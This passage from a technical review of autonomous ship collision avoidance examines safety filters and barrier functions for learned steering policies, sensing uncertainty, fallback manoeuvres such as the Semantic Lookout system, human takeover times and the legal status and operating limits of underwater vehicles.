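The violation count includes every 10-second step in which a stand-on ship strays from its course, so one long mistake counts several times. Even so, the rule reward reduced violations only slightly, while the filter eliminated them. The filter reduced performance modestly when the policy trained with it. Own ship reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often than with the reward alone, and the average voyage lasted 647 s instead of 544 s.

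Adding the filter after training reduced performance far more. Krasowski and Althoff think the likely cause is distribution shift, where the filter steers own ship into situations the policy rarely or never encountered in training. A policy that has always taken the short way past another ship has had little training in returning to its route after a forced turn of 27 degrees or more.

The voyage times fit this explanation. If every failed voyage had run to the 1,700 s time limit, the average would have been at least 890 s, but it was 702 s. Since there were no collisions, many of the failures must have come from own ship leaving the permitted area or stopping, which suggests that the policy was failing to navigate to the goal rather than just running out of time. Krasowski and Althoff did not test the explanation directly, for example by training the policy a little longer with the filter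 switched on.

They also tested the policies on 49 encounters from a month of AIS records off the US coast, replacing one of the recorded ships with own ship. Adding the filter late reduced the rule-rewarded policy's arrivals only from 84.7% to 82.4%. These encounters were easier, and the emergency controller took over in about 2% of time steps, compared with 10% in the constructed encounters, so the filter pushed the policy off its familiar routes less often. The policy collided in two of 490 voyages (0.41%) without the filter and, again, in none with it.

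### The guarantee and its premises

The proof shows that own ship's track satisfies the formulas if a list of premises holds. It does not show that own ship will never collide. Krasowski and Althoff observed no collisions in their tests, but they could not have proved that there would never be one, because their emergency controller is unproved. The table gives each premise and an encounter that breaks it.

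| Premise | Encounter that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Open sea, with no shallows or traffic lanes | A shoal lies to starboard. The search does not consult a chart, so it may permit only turns that run own ship aground. |
| Only two ships | In the three-ship crossing, own ship must turn for Ship B and hold its course for Ship A. No action passes both checks. |
| Both ships power-driven | A trawler with its net out approaches from port. Rule 18 requires own ship to keep clear, but the filter permits only holding course. |
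| Own ship moves exactly as the model predicts | A loaded ship takes time to start turning, and a current carries it sideways. |
| No measurement error | A bearing error of one degree moves a ship from the front sector to the left one, and own ship holds its course when it should turn. |
| No encounter under way at the start | Radar first detects a small boat when it is already close and on a collision course. |
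| Other ship no faster than 10 m/s, acceleration at most 0.045 m/s² | A fast crew boat approaches. |

The 17-ton vessel that Cui and colleagues used in their sea trials has a top speed of 32 knots (16.5 m/s). If the crew boat is as fast, it can travel about 2,960 m in three minutes, but the software allows for at most 1,800 m for any ship. The boat could be more than a kilometre outside the region the software calculates for it, and the emergency controller would take over too late.

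A monitor checking the formulas might not detect the problem. The formulas define an emergency using the same speed limit, so own ship could satisfy them while the boat sped toward it. The proof would still be valid, but "emergency" would no longer mean that a collision was close.

The acceleration limit is even easier to break, because a turning ship accelerates sideways by its speed times its turning rate. At 7 m/s, the 27-degree turn in the search requires 0.084 m/s², almost twice the limit. If two ships running this software met head-on, both would turn to starboard as Rule 14 requires, and each would exceed the limit used in the other's filter. Engineers could raise the limit to 0.084 m/s², but the region after three minutes would extend up to about 1,360 m instead of 729 m. Emergencies would start earlier and interrupt more ordinary give-way turns.

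The proof also assumes that the search finds a manoeuvre that passes the check. Krasowski and Althoff describe an empty search result only for the stand-on ship, which holds its course anyway. They do not specify what the policy may do if own ship has to give way and every manoeuvre fails the check.

### A filter in crowded coastal water

Since 2024, Müller and colleagues, including Krasowski and Althoff, have improved the training encounters but still consider only two ships on the open sea, while Cui and colleagues have used a filter, the geometric check on headings, that handles several vessels and coastlines at once. Cui and colleagues offer no proof, and their filter looks only a short time ahead, for example five control steps, but it roughly halved the training their policy needed.

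On the real boat, five steps last five seconds and cover about 26 m, which is very little warning. The filter also assumes that the boat moves in the new direction immediately.

In sea trials, Cui and colleagues tested a version of their policy that had no memory of earlier observations and so could not allow for the boat's momentum. It steered erratically and collided with obstacles even though the filter was active. (The fixed obstacles and coastline were virtual.) The team concluded that the filter gives "only partial protection" because real boats do not move as simply as it assumes. The full policy, which used a sequence of past observations, completed its trials without a collision.

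### Replacing or correcting the policy's choice

A filter can also let the policy choose an action and then intervene, instead of removing options in advance. With action replacement, the software checks the chosen action and substitutes a verified one if it fails the check. In the worked crossing, the software would replace a port turn with one of the two starboard turns. It has to check only one choice and keep one verified alternative ready, but the policy does not choose the alternative. With action projection, the software looks for the safe command closest to the one the policy chose. This suits ships because their rudder and throttle can take any value in a range.

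A predictive safety filter is a form of projection. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) combined one with reinforcement learning for vessels, and *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) used the same method in a virtual copy of a vessel. At each step, the filter simulates own ship's motion some way ahead and searches for the smallest change to the policy's command that keeps the whole predicted track safe. The track must also end in a terminal safe set, a group of states from which the ship can stay safe indefinitely. Without this condition, the filter could approve a track that is safe until the prediction ends but hits a breakwater a few seconds later.

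This method can use a more realistic model of own ship than the 2024 proof does, and it is not limited to 49 commands. But the software has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and its guarantee depends on how accurate the model and the forecast of other ships' movements are.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the long prediction by testing the present moment. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the ship is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

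dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. As the ship nears the edge, h must fall more and more slowly, and at the edge it must not fall at all. If h starts positive and some command always satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative.

*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) sets h = d² − r², where d is the distance between two boats and r is a safety radius of 15 m. With the paper's α of 1 per second, and ignoring how the boats turn, two boats heading straight for each other may close at no more than (d² − 15²)/(2d) m/s, which is about 11 m/s at 30 m, 4.4 m/s at 20 m and zero at 15 m.

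Their filter assumes that the other boat will make whatever move reduces h fastest, within its limits of speed and turning, so it does not need that boat to hold its course or obey any rule. Each additional boat adds a condition. The filter still requires own boat to know where the others are, to know their limits, and to be able to move away at least as fast as they can approach. The fast crew boat would break the last of these requirements too.

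Paine and colleagues mainly tested the filter on a controller with programmed COLREGs behaviours, not a learned policy. In other trials, they used it to protect large groups of uncrewed boats running learned behaviours, but describe those results only in general terms. In the simulations, small boats repeatedly crossed a 64 m circle at the same time, for 100,000 encounters per set-up.

| Set-up | Collisions (under 3 m) | Near misses (under 10 m) | Extra distance |
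|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs behaviours only | 34 | 929 | 3.6% |
| Barrier filter only | 0 | 174 | 25% |
| Both | 0 | 13 | 5.4% |

The filter prevented collisions, but the near misses show that its guarantee of at least 15 m between boats did not hold exactly. The software measures from a point 2 m ahead of each boat's pivot, which could explain at most 4 m of the shortfall. Simulated wind and waves also pushed the boats off course, and when no command satisfied every condition, the software relaxed one as little as possible. The COLREGs behaviours helped by resolving most encounters before the filter had to act. In tests on the water, three uncrewed boats with the filter also avoided one another and a crewed boat whose driver deliberately broke the rules.

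Trende and Ögren (2026), in *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat*, drop the assumption that a boat can slow down. Their boat moves at constant speed and has a minimum turning radius. They represent an obstacle as everything beyond a straight line and require enough room to turn away before reaching the line. With a turning radius of 1.6 m, a boat heading straight for a stationary line needs 1.6 m of room. It needs about 3.1 m if the line advances at half the boat's speed, and about 5 m if the line matches the boat's speed, because the boat has to turn all the way around. If the line is faster still, there is "no escape" and the proof fails. A faster crew boat is not an infinitely long line, so a slower vessel could often still move out of its way, but the proof would not cover that case.

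Trende and Ögren prove that, as long as the line is no faster than the boat, their set of safe states is as large as it can be, because from any state outside it, no steering could keep the boat from crossing the line. The filter intervenes before the boat reaches the edge of this set because it limits how fast h may fall. At the simulated speed of 0.8 m/s, it starts to correct a boat heading straight for a stationary line once h drops below 8 m. In simulation, the average delay was 6.8 s, compared with 10.3 s for the best of three other methods. The delay is short because the boat passes very close to the obstacle, at about 0.1 m on average. To comply with the COLREGs, engineers would have to enlarge the obstacle by a safe distance and add a preference for starboard, because the filter accepts whichever turn is closest to the desired command.

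*Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* combines a barrier function with a learned policy without assuming perfect measurement. Its filter widens the velocity obstacle according to the estimated tracking error, but permits a velocity inside it if own ship still has room to brake or turn. The researchers simulated two-metre boats with three to ten others around them and added the filter only after training. The filter raised the share of successful voyages from 83.6% to 93.6%, whereas that share fell steeply when Krasowski and Althoff added their filter after training. One probable reason is that this filter makes small corrections, while theirs forces turns of at least 27 degrees. The unfiltered policy also failed more often than theirs, which left more room for improvement.

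Compliance with the COLREGs rose only slightly, from 49.0% to 52.3% of the head-on and give-way crossing encounters. The filter requires commands to keep a safe distance but treats the turn to starboard only as a preference. With ten other boats, 18% of voyages still failed.

The proof for this filter covers one other ship moving at constant velocity. It also assumes that a suitable command always exists and that h remains non-negative each time the software updates its estimate of the other ship. If the estimated position of that ship suddenly jumps 50 m closer, h can become negative even if own ship has manoeuvred correctly, and the proof no longer applies.

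## Uncertain sensing, operating limits and human takeover

The filters in the previous section take as input a list of nearby vessels, with a position and velocity for each. At sea, this list contains errors and sometimes omits a vessel. Software can allow for errors whose size it can estimate. To handle the rest, designers limit the conditions in which the ship may steer itself, define what it does outside those conditions, and rely on a person to take over.

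### What the software may not know

The software can be wrong about where another vessel is. A small boat without AIS may return only a weak radar echo, so own ship detects it late and has to estimate its motion from a few scattered points. This uncertainty shrinks as measurements accumulate.

The software can also misidentify the vessel. Glare from a low sun can hide a trawler's fishing signals from the cameras while radar still fixes its position accurately. If the software takes the trawler for an ordinary power-driven vessel, own ship may hold its course when it should give way. The trawler's net can also extend far behind it without showing on radar. In the worked crossing, own ship passes astern of the other ship, where a trawler's net would be.

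Even with perfect sensors, the other vessel's next move is uncertain. With a more accurate position, the crew of Verity or Polesie still would not have known whether the other ship was about to turn.

The whole scene may also be unlike anything in the training data. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diver-down flag, the blue and white signal that there are divers in the water. A detector trained on ships and buoys may correctly label the buoy that carries the flag as a buoy. The software then plans a close pass around a small fixed object, although there may be people just below the surface. Even a position estimate accurate to a few centimetres would not make that pass safer.

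### A five-degree error in the worked crossing

In the worked crossing, the ships start 4,243 m apart and the other ship heads west. Suppose own ship's software estimates the other ship's course as 270 degrees when it is actually 265. An error in the other ship's course rotates the relative velocity by half the error, just as a turn by own ship rotates it by half the turn. The software therefore predicts a collision if neither ship manoeuvres, but the ships would actually pass 185 m apart.

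The error matters more once own ship has turned. After a 30-degree turn to starboard, the software predicts a passing distance of about 1,100 m. The true distance is 4,243 × sin(12.5°), or 918 m, just under the half a nautical mile that English judges expect. If the error were in the opposite direction, the ships would pass about 1,280 m apart.

The same error has a larger effect at longer range. Twelve minutes before the collision, when the judges think own ship should act, the ships are about 7,100 m apart and a five-degree error shifts the predicted passing distance by about 310 m. Own ship therefore has to act when its prediction is least accurate, and if it waits for a better prediction, it needs a larger turn.

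Errors of this size arise easily. Suppose each radar fix is off by about 20 m to one side of the other ship's track. Two fixes taken 30 seconds apart span 210 m of travel, and their combined error of about 28 m makes the calculated course wrong by nearly 8 degrees. If the fixes are two minutes apart, they span 840 m and the error falls to about 2 degrees. But software that averages over two minutes takes longer to detect that the other ship has turned.

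### Tracking filters and how far to trust them

Most tracking software manages this trade-off with a Kalman filter, which repeats three steps for each vessel. It predicts the vessel's new position from the last estimate, usually assuming constant velocity. It then compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves the estimate from the predicted position part of the way towards the measured one. If the typical error is 30 m for the prediction and 10 m for the radar measurement, the estimate moves 90% of the way, because 30²/(30² + 10²) = 0.9. If the two errors are swapped, it moves 10% of the way.

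The filter also estimates the size of its own error. It calculates this from noise levels that engineers entered beforehand, so the estimate can be badly wrong. If spray makes the radar ten times noisier than the engineers assumed, the estimate stays just as small, and a planner that relies on it leaves too little room.

*Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* uses the gaps between predictions and measurements to detect this. If the filter's figures imply gaps of about 30 m and the actual gaps are nearer 100 m, the filter is overconfident. From the gaps, the software estimates the true error and calculates a trust factor

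t = 1/(D + 1)

where D is the difference between the reported and the estimated error, on a normalised scale. If they agree, t is 1. If D is 4, t is 0.2. With several vessels nearby, the software takes the lowest trust factor among those that pose a risk.

The trust factor, t, changes how the policy learns. During reinforcement learning, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and these estimates guide changes to the policy. In an established form of noise-aware training, the critic also estimates how unpredictable the reward is, and unpredictable situations count for less. But a reward can be predictable even when the position fed to the critic is wrong. The researchers therefore multiply each sample's contribution to the critic's training by t, so a sample with a trust factor of 0.2 counts a fifth as much as one with a trust factor of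 1.

They tested the method in simulation, where a two-metre boat shared a 32 m square with three to six other boats. For three seconds of each voyage, measurements arrived two seconds late, with ten times the noise the filter assumed. At the policy's average speed of about 1.3 m/s, a boat moves more than its own length in two seconds.

| Method | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-weighted critic | 91.4% | 8.5% |
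| Noise-aware critic | 86.1% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary critic | 79.7% | 20.2% |
| Predictive controller with COLREGs terms, no learning | 33.6% | 61.3% |

The improvement is statistically significant over the ordinary critic but not over the noise-aware critic. The researchers trained each learned policy five times, and the noise-aware version's success rate had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points across runs. The predictive controller is a weak benchmark because it collided in most voyages and took 298 ms per decision in a system that issues a command every 100 ms.

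The trust factor is not used in steering after training. Instead, when the safety filter from the previous section widens a velocity obstacle, it allows for an error large enough to cover both the reported and the estimated figures. In the worked crossing, with half a mile of clearance, 100 m of position uncertainty would widen the cone's half-angle from 12.6 to 14.3 degrees, and own ship would need to turn 29 degrees instead of 25.

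The widening accounts only for errors in position. The formula treats the estimated velocity as exact, so the five-degree course error above would not widen the cone, although it shifts the passing distance by 180 m. All the other boats in the tests kept a constant velocity, so the tests did not cover uncertainty about what other boats will do. An undetected boat has no track, and therefore no error estimate for widening a cone.

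### Operating limits

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which an autonomous function is designed to work. A camera detector's ODD might be daylight, visibility above one kilometre and no direct sun in the lens. The operational envelope covers the whole ship, including all its functions and their limits. Christensen and colleagues take both terms from the 2024 draft of the MASS Code. Under that draft, a function outside its ODD is in a degraded state, and a ship that exceeds its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state. If glare blinds the cameras in open water, the detector has left its ODD, but radar may keep the ship within its envelope. In a harbour full of kayaks, the same glare could put the ship outside its envelope.

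Some limits are better expressed as a relation between two quantities than as a fixed cut-off. A safe speed under Rule 6, for example, depends on how far away the ship can detect a hazard. Suppose own ship slows at 0.05 m/s², so that it needs 490 m to stop from 7 m/s and 250 m from 5 m/s. If glare reduces the range at which the cameras reliably detect small boats from 600 m to 300 m, own ship can stay within its limits by slowing to about 5 m/s.

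Software can check visibility, wind and daylight against a list. Checking whether a neural network is still competent is harder because, as Christensen and colleagues point out, the limits of its competence are implicit in its training data. For example, a diver-down flag can appear on a clear, calm day that meets every condition in the written ODD.

### When stopping is not safe

Stopping to wait for help, the obvious fallback, can create a new danger. Suppose the other ship in the worked crossing is also autonomous. Own ship has turned 30 degrees to starboard to pass astern of it, and its new track crosses the other ship's track about 1,270 m ahead of where the other ship started. The other ship should pass that point after three minutes, about five minutes before own ship gets there. If a camera fault triggers the fallback and the other ship stops at that point, own ship is heading straight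 for it.

Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem experimentally in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. A simulated passenger ferry crossing a canal in Trondheim, Norway, detects a boat 40 m away and slows to a stop to let it pass. Stopping puts the ferry in the path of a second boat, which will hit it unless a person takes over.

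Staying in one place also takes power and suitable thrusters. Most merchant ships steer with a rudder that needs water flowing past it, so they lose control of their heading as they slow down. A current of one knot carries a drifting ship about 300 m in ten minutes. A ship can anchor where the water is shallow enough, but not in a busy channel where other vessels need the space.

Other possible fallbacks are to hold course at reduced speed, turn away from a hazard or head for a waiting area chosen in advance. The right one depends on the surroundings, so the ship needs to perceive them correctly just when its perception may have failed. For example, a fallback triggered by glare on a camera offers little protection if it relies on that same camera.

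### Semantic Lookout

Christensen and colleagues developed Semantic Lookout, which uses a vision-language model to choose a fallback manoeuvre when the right action depends on what an object means. The model takes images and text as input and produces text. The researchers tested the system on milliAmpere1, a five-metre electric research vessel at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

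After an alert, the system works as follows:

1. It takes a single image from the forward camera, and a conventional network marks which pixels are water.
2. It generates short, straight paths leading forward from the bow. It keeps a path only if every visible point on it is water and lies at least 40 pixels from anything that is not.
3. It reduces these to at most 15 well-spread paths, numbers them and draws them on the image. Option 0 is to hold position.
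4. The vision-language model describes the hazard, explains why it matters and picks one number.
5. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot until an operator takes over or the alert clears.

If the model does not respond, returns an invalid answer or has no paths to choose from, the vessel holds position. The model can only select from the paths it is given, so a misunderstanding can at worst lead to an unsuitable path across water that looked clear.

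The check also has gaps. Its 40-pixel margin corresponds to a much shorter distance near the bow, where the margin matters more, than far away. The system also freezes the paths when the alert comes and does not replan. If the model takes 30 seconds to respond, a boat moving at five knots covers 77 m in that time and may then be on the chosen path. Christensen and colleagues assume that their own vessel is at rest when the alert comes, but a ship moving at 7 m/s would travel 210 m in the same 30 seconds.

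A separate monitor is designed to raise the alert. A vision-language model summarises each camera image in a sentence, and software raises an alert if that sentence is not similar enough to any of 1,000 descriptions of ordinary scenes. In a small test, the monitor flagged all ten artificial anomalies, including a burning dock and floating containers, but also about 4% of 100 ordinary images. The anomalies were conspicuous, and the monitor could miss a smaller detail. If the summary left out a small flag on a buoy, for example, it would resemble the description of an ordinary scene and the monitor would not raise an alert.

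### Results on 40 harbour scenes

The 40 test scenes were divided equally among diver-down flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The flags and people were real, while an image generator added the fires and signs to real photographs. Christensen and colleagues scored each description from 0 to 1, giving half the weight to recognising the hazard and a quarter each to its implications and the proposed action. GPT-5 scored 0.87 in about 30 seconds and did no better when it took a minute. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. The grader, also a version of GPT-5, was not shown which model had written each answer, but it may still have given higher scores to wording like its own.

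Scores varied widely between hazards. The lowest-scoring quarter of all answers included 64% of the descriptions of diver-down flags, compared with 30% for people in the water, 12% for signs and 1% for fires. The models often mistook the flag for a buoy or other clutter. They did worst on the two real hazards, so the artificial scenes may have inflated the overall score.

Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people marked the acceptable options in each image, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them agreed.

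| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the preferred choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, majority of three answers | 27 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

The model's choice was unacceptable in about a third of the scenes. With only 40 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate runs from 52% to 80%, which overlaps the intervals for both simple rules. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

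In simulations of the ten fire scenes, following the model's chosen path left the vessel an average of 3.5 m further from the fire after a minute. Holding position left the distance unchanged, and holding course brought the vessel 4.3 m closer. After ten seconds, however, the model's choices had brought the vessel slightly closer on average. All the paths lead forward, so the vessel can steer around a fire ahead but cannot back away from it.

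### The field run

Christensen and colleagues then ran the system five times in a harbour basin, with a diver-down flag on a blue buoy. In the run they describe in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path that kept well clear of it. The operator then took over by joystick from a control room on shore and brought the vessel to a dock. All five operators docked safely, although three had never driven a boat.

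The runs show that the software, vessel and control room work together, but they do not test the whole chain. The researchers raised each alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. They led each operator to the controls only after the vessel had begun its manoeuvre, so the runs did not measure how long a distracted person takes to respond. The operators had also been told to expect an anomaly. They found the model's explanations too long to read under pressure and struggled to divide their attention between the camera view and the map.

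The joystick takes priority gradually. When the operator first moves it, the software's command keeps its full weight and the operator's command gets half weight. The weights then shift until only the operator's command counts, becoming equal a third of the way through the transition. Until they are equal, a full joystick command would not overcome full thrust from the software in the opposite direction. This is unlikely to matter at one knot, but on a faster vessel it would delay an emergency correction.

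### Whether a person takes over in time

Semantic Lookout has to keep the vessel safe until an operator takes control. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on highly automated inland vessels, in which Shyshova and colleagues found that takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios.

Cheng and colleagues tested takeover with the simulated Trondheim ferry, using 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games. Each participant watched one ferry in light traffic or three ferries in heavier traffic, for 5 or 30 minutes. The second boat appeared 20 or 60 seconds before the collision, with or without a warning on the screen. The table shows the share of participants who took control before the collision.

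| Time available | Warning | One ferry | Three ferries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | Yes | 100% | 75% |
| 20 s | No | 75% | 0% |
| 60 s | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 60 s | No | 100% | 100% |

When participants were monitoring three ferries and had 20 seconds to take over without a warning, none did so in time. The groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain, but the effects of time, warning and workload were all statistically significant. Navigators did no better than gamers. Half an hour of monitoring had no significant effect on whether people took over in time, though a real shift lasts much longer.

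A takeover counted as timely even if it came a moment before the collision, so the 100% figures for 60 seconds make the result look safer than it was. Cheng and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required the ferry to be at least 15.4 m (the combined length of the ferry and one boat) from both boats at takeover. They estimate that 69% of takeovers would meet this standard with 60 seconds available, and 20% with 20 seconds. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took over, and three ended in a collision afterwards.

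On a large ship, the crew has more time to take control but also takes longer to respond. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 ship's captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, which resembles an autonomous system calling a crew member who is resting. The captains said that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and some needed as long as ten. In the most stressful cases they remembered, they had about eight minutes to act.

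These times were recalled rather than measured, and they include the walk to the bridge. An operator already at a shore console would save that time. But captains also get an explanation from the officer who called them, while a remote operator may have only the alarms. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, adds that remote operators lack the physical cues available on board and so depend more on the technology.

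The table shows how a delay changes the turn a person must make to pass half a mile astern of the other ship in the worked crossing. It assumes that own ship's software raises an alert at the start and holds its course until the person acts.

| Delay before the turn | Distance between the ships | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,243 m | 25° |
| 20 s | about 4,040 m | 26° |
| 60 s | about 3,650 m | 29° |
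| 3 minutes | about 2,460 m | 44° |
| 5 minutes | about 1,270 m | 93° |

A 20-second takeover is almost harmless in open water but can be fatal in a canal. In this example, the alert comes seven minutes before the collision, compared with 38 seconds for the radar alarm on Apache. A three-minute takeover is still manageable in this encounter, but a ten-minute takeover would come almost three minutes after the collision. An ODD that relies on human takeover therefore needs to specify how early the software can detect that a human must take over, as well as how quickly people respond.

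### One operator and several vessels

Remote operation saves little labour if each ship needs its own operator, so companies hope that one person can supervise several. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, report that participants performed worse with three ferries than with one. They appear to describe the same 32-person experiment as Cheng and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The three-ferry sessions also had up to 15 other boats, against fewer than ten in the single-ferry sessions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of supervising more ferries from that of heavier traffic.

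Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways to supervise an autonomous ship. A backup operator follows the navigational information and decides whether to intervene, while a passive operator stands by until the system asks for help. One person can cover more ships by standing by, but only if the software recognises every situation it cannot handle. If it misses one, the operator may miss it too. In the sessions without a warning, most participants noticed the second boat within 20 seconds when they had one ferry to watch, but none did when they had three.

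False alarms add to operators' workload. The Semantic Lookout monitor processes an image every one or two seconds. If it wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary images at random, each vessel would produce a false alarm about every 25 to 50 seconds, and an operator with ten vessels would get one every few seconds. But successive images look alike, so the false alarms would probably come in clusters. Requiring several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm would remove some false alarms but delay genuine ones.

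Even with no false alarms, two ships may need help at once. Suppose each of ten ships needs five minutes of attention at a random time in an eight-hour shift. While the operator is helping one, there is about a 9% chance that another will call. In practice the calls would cluster, because fog or low sun can affect every vessel in a harbour at once. The last ship in the queue then has to stay in its fallback state until the operator has helped all the others. Christensen and colleagues simulated their fallback manoeuvre for only one minute, with a fire that did not move.

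## Underwater vehicles

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no crew and no tether, and usually nobody can take it over while it is submerged. Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged AUV has no AIS, radar or satellite positioning. It can exchange short messages by sound if a ship or beacon is close enough. *The Seabots are Coming Here* (Allen, 2012) notes that full autonomy is more common underwater than on the surface because underwater communication is so restricted.

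An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) spends most of its mission where there is no traffic to give way to. The main dangers there are water pressure, the seabed and running out of power, and the most likely loss is the vehicle. It puts people at risk mainly when it surfaces.

### Whether an AUV is a vessel

The COLREGs apply to craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy point out in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles* that this wording, read literally, excludes most uncrewed craft because they carry neither passengers nor cargo. They doubt that survey data could count as cargo. The words "on water" are a further obstacle for underwater craft.

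The main argument for treating underwater vehicles as ships comes from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under the heading "Rules applicable to all ships", it requires submarines and "other underwater vehicles" to surface and show their flag when they pass through another state's territorial sea. But the convention never defines "ship", and Veal and colleagues conclude that it leaves the definition to the flag state.

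Countries define ships and vessels differently. German case law requires a ship to be of more than insignificant size, which may exclude small AUVs, while Australian law lists submersibles among vessels, as Lemon shows in *Autonomous shipping from a regulatory perspective* (2018). In December 2016, the Chinese navy took a US Navy underwater vehicle from the South China Sea. The United States called it a vessel with sovereign immunity, and China called it an unidentified device. China returned it, but the two governments never settled its status. UNSW's *Uncharted Waters* (2025) reports that states still classify AUVs inconsistently.

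Whether a craft is legally a vessel may matter less for collision avoidance. Veal and colleagues argue that even if it is not, its operator owes other seafarers a duty of care and can best meet it by following the COLREGs. They doubt, however, that an unsupervised autonomous craft can yet comply with Rule 2, because it would have to judge when good seamanship requires a departure from the other rules. They think it could comply if a remote operator supervised it permanently and could take control immediately, but a submerged AUV cannot meet that condition.

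In 2011, an advisory council to the US Coast Guard proposed classing an unmanned vessel operating autonomously as "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre", so that most other vessels would have to keep clear of it. The council also proposed limiting the lookout duty to manned vessels. Allen objects that crews cannot keep clear of craft designed to avoid detection. The proposal would also give two identical craft with identical software different duties if one carried a person who only watched the screens.

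### Submerged, surfacing and drifting

The COLREGs do not expressly exclude submerged craft. Veal and colleagues infer from the steering rules that the regulations apply only at the surface, and they know of no equivalent rules for underwater traffic. If two AUVs meet at a depth of 200 m, no rule determines which gives way, or whether one should pass above the other. A duty of care should still apply, but no statute or court has set its standard.

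The hardest case is an AUV that surfaces in the path of a ship. If it surfaces 200 m ahead of a ship 30 m wide, with a draught of 10 m and a speed of 7 m/s, the ship will reach it in about 29 seconds. The ship cannot stop in that distance, even if its crew notices the AUV at once. The rules, however, are written for give-way vessels that have minutes to act.

The AUV has slightly better options. At 1.5 m/s it could move 43 m sideways, enough to clear half the ship's width if it started at full speed in the right direction. If it could dive at 0.5 m/s, it would be 14 m down when the ship arrived, only 4 m below the hull. But if it had surfaced by dropping ballast, it would be too buoyant to dive.

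An autonomous underwater vehicle has to avoid ships before it starts to rise. It can wait below the deepest hulls and listen for propellers, but listening does not reveal a drifting ship or a yacht under sail. An ascent from 30 m at 0.5 m/s takes a minute, during which a ship moving at 7 m/s travels 420 m.

Operators can also choose where to surface by estimating the risk beforehand. Merckelbach (2011) did this for gliders, small AUVs that move by changing their buoyancy and surface regularly to transmit data. The method divides the sea into squares and uses AIS records to count the ships in each. For one square, the probability of a collision is roughly

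(ships expected while the glider crosses) × (ship's width ÷ width of the square) × (share of time the glider is shallow enough to be hit)

If six ships a day cross a square 1 km wide, and a glider takes an hour to cross it, the expected number of ships during the glider's crossing is 0.25. If the ships are 30 m wide and the glider spends a fifth of its time shallow enough for a hull to hit it, the probability of a collision is 0.25 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.0015. Over 100 such squares, the probability of at least one collision is about 14%. In shallower water, where the glider might be within reach of a hull half the time, it would be about 31%.

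In *On the probability of underwater glider loss due to collision* (2013), Merckelbach applied the method to the German Bight, where Verity later sank, and checked it against more detailed simulations. The formula assumes that neither craft reacts to the other, which is realistic for a glider that crews can hardly see. It also omits boats without AIS. A large steel ship would destroy a 50–60 kg glider without being damaged, but a fast fibreglass-hulled boat could suffer serious damage.

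An AUV drifting on the surface needs to be visible. Lloyd's Register's *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) requires surfaced craft to show suitable lights and shapes and make sound signals. A small AUV may have nowhere to mount the equipment, although the COLREGs let governments accept the closest possible compliance for vessels of special construction. The AUV's status under Rule 18 is also uncertain. It might count as not under command if its battery is dead, since an exceptional circumstance prevents it from manoeuvring, but it would not if it is drifting as planned while it waits for collection.

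### Limits that replace the encounter rules

A submerged AUV has a set of limits instead of duties towards other vessels, and a response for each limit it reaches or breaks.

| Limit | What it guards against | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | Pressure crushing the hull | Rise |
| Minimum altitude, the height above the seabed | Hitting the bottom | Rise |
| Minimum depth outside surfacing areas | Collision with ships | Stay deep |
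| Exclusion zone, for example around an oil platform | Collision or entanglement | Turn away |
| Energy reserve | Losing power before recovery | End the mission and return |
| Maximum time without contact | Operators losing track of the AUV | Go to a meeting point or surface |

These limits are easier to write as formulas than the COLREGs are, because the AUV can measure or estimate most of the quantities itself. For example, the minimum-depth limit could be written as G( depth < 30 m ⇒ inside surfacing area ). But the limits can conflict. If the AUV must also stay 10 m above the seabed, it has no permitted depth outside a surfacing area in water shallower than 40 m. If its battery runs low under a shipping lane, the energy limit may require it to surface while the depth limit forbids it. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

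The last resort is to abort the mission by dropping a ballast weight, which makes the AUV float up. The drop needs no propulsion, and if an electromagnet holds the weight, it needs no power or working software either, because the weight falls when the current stops. However, the AUV can no longer control where it surfaces.

Missions often end early. Using data from 205 glider missions by 12 European institutes, researchers estimated a 59% probability that a technical failure would cut short a shallow-water glider's 30-day mission, and a 50% probability for a deep-water glider's 90-day mission. Most of these failures need not lead to the loss of the glider, but operators should expect unplanned surfacings and check the traffic along the whole route.

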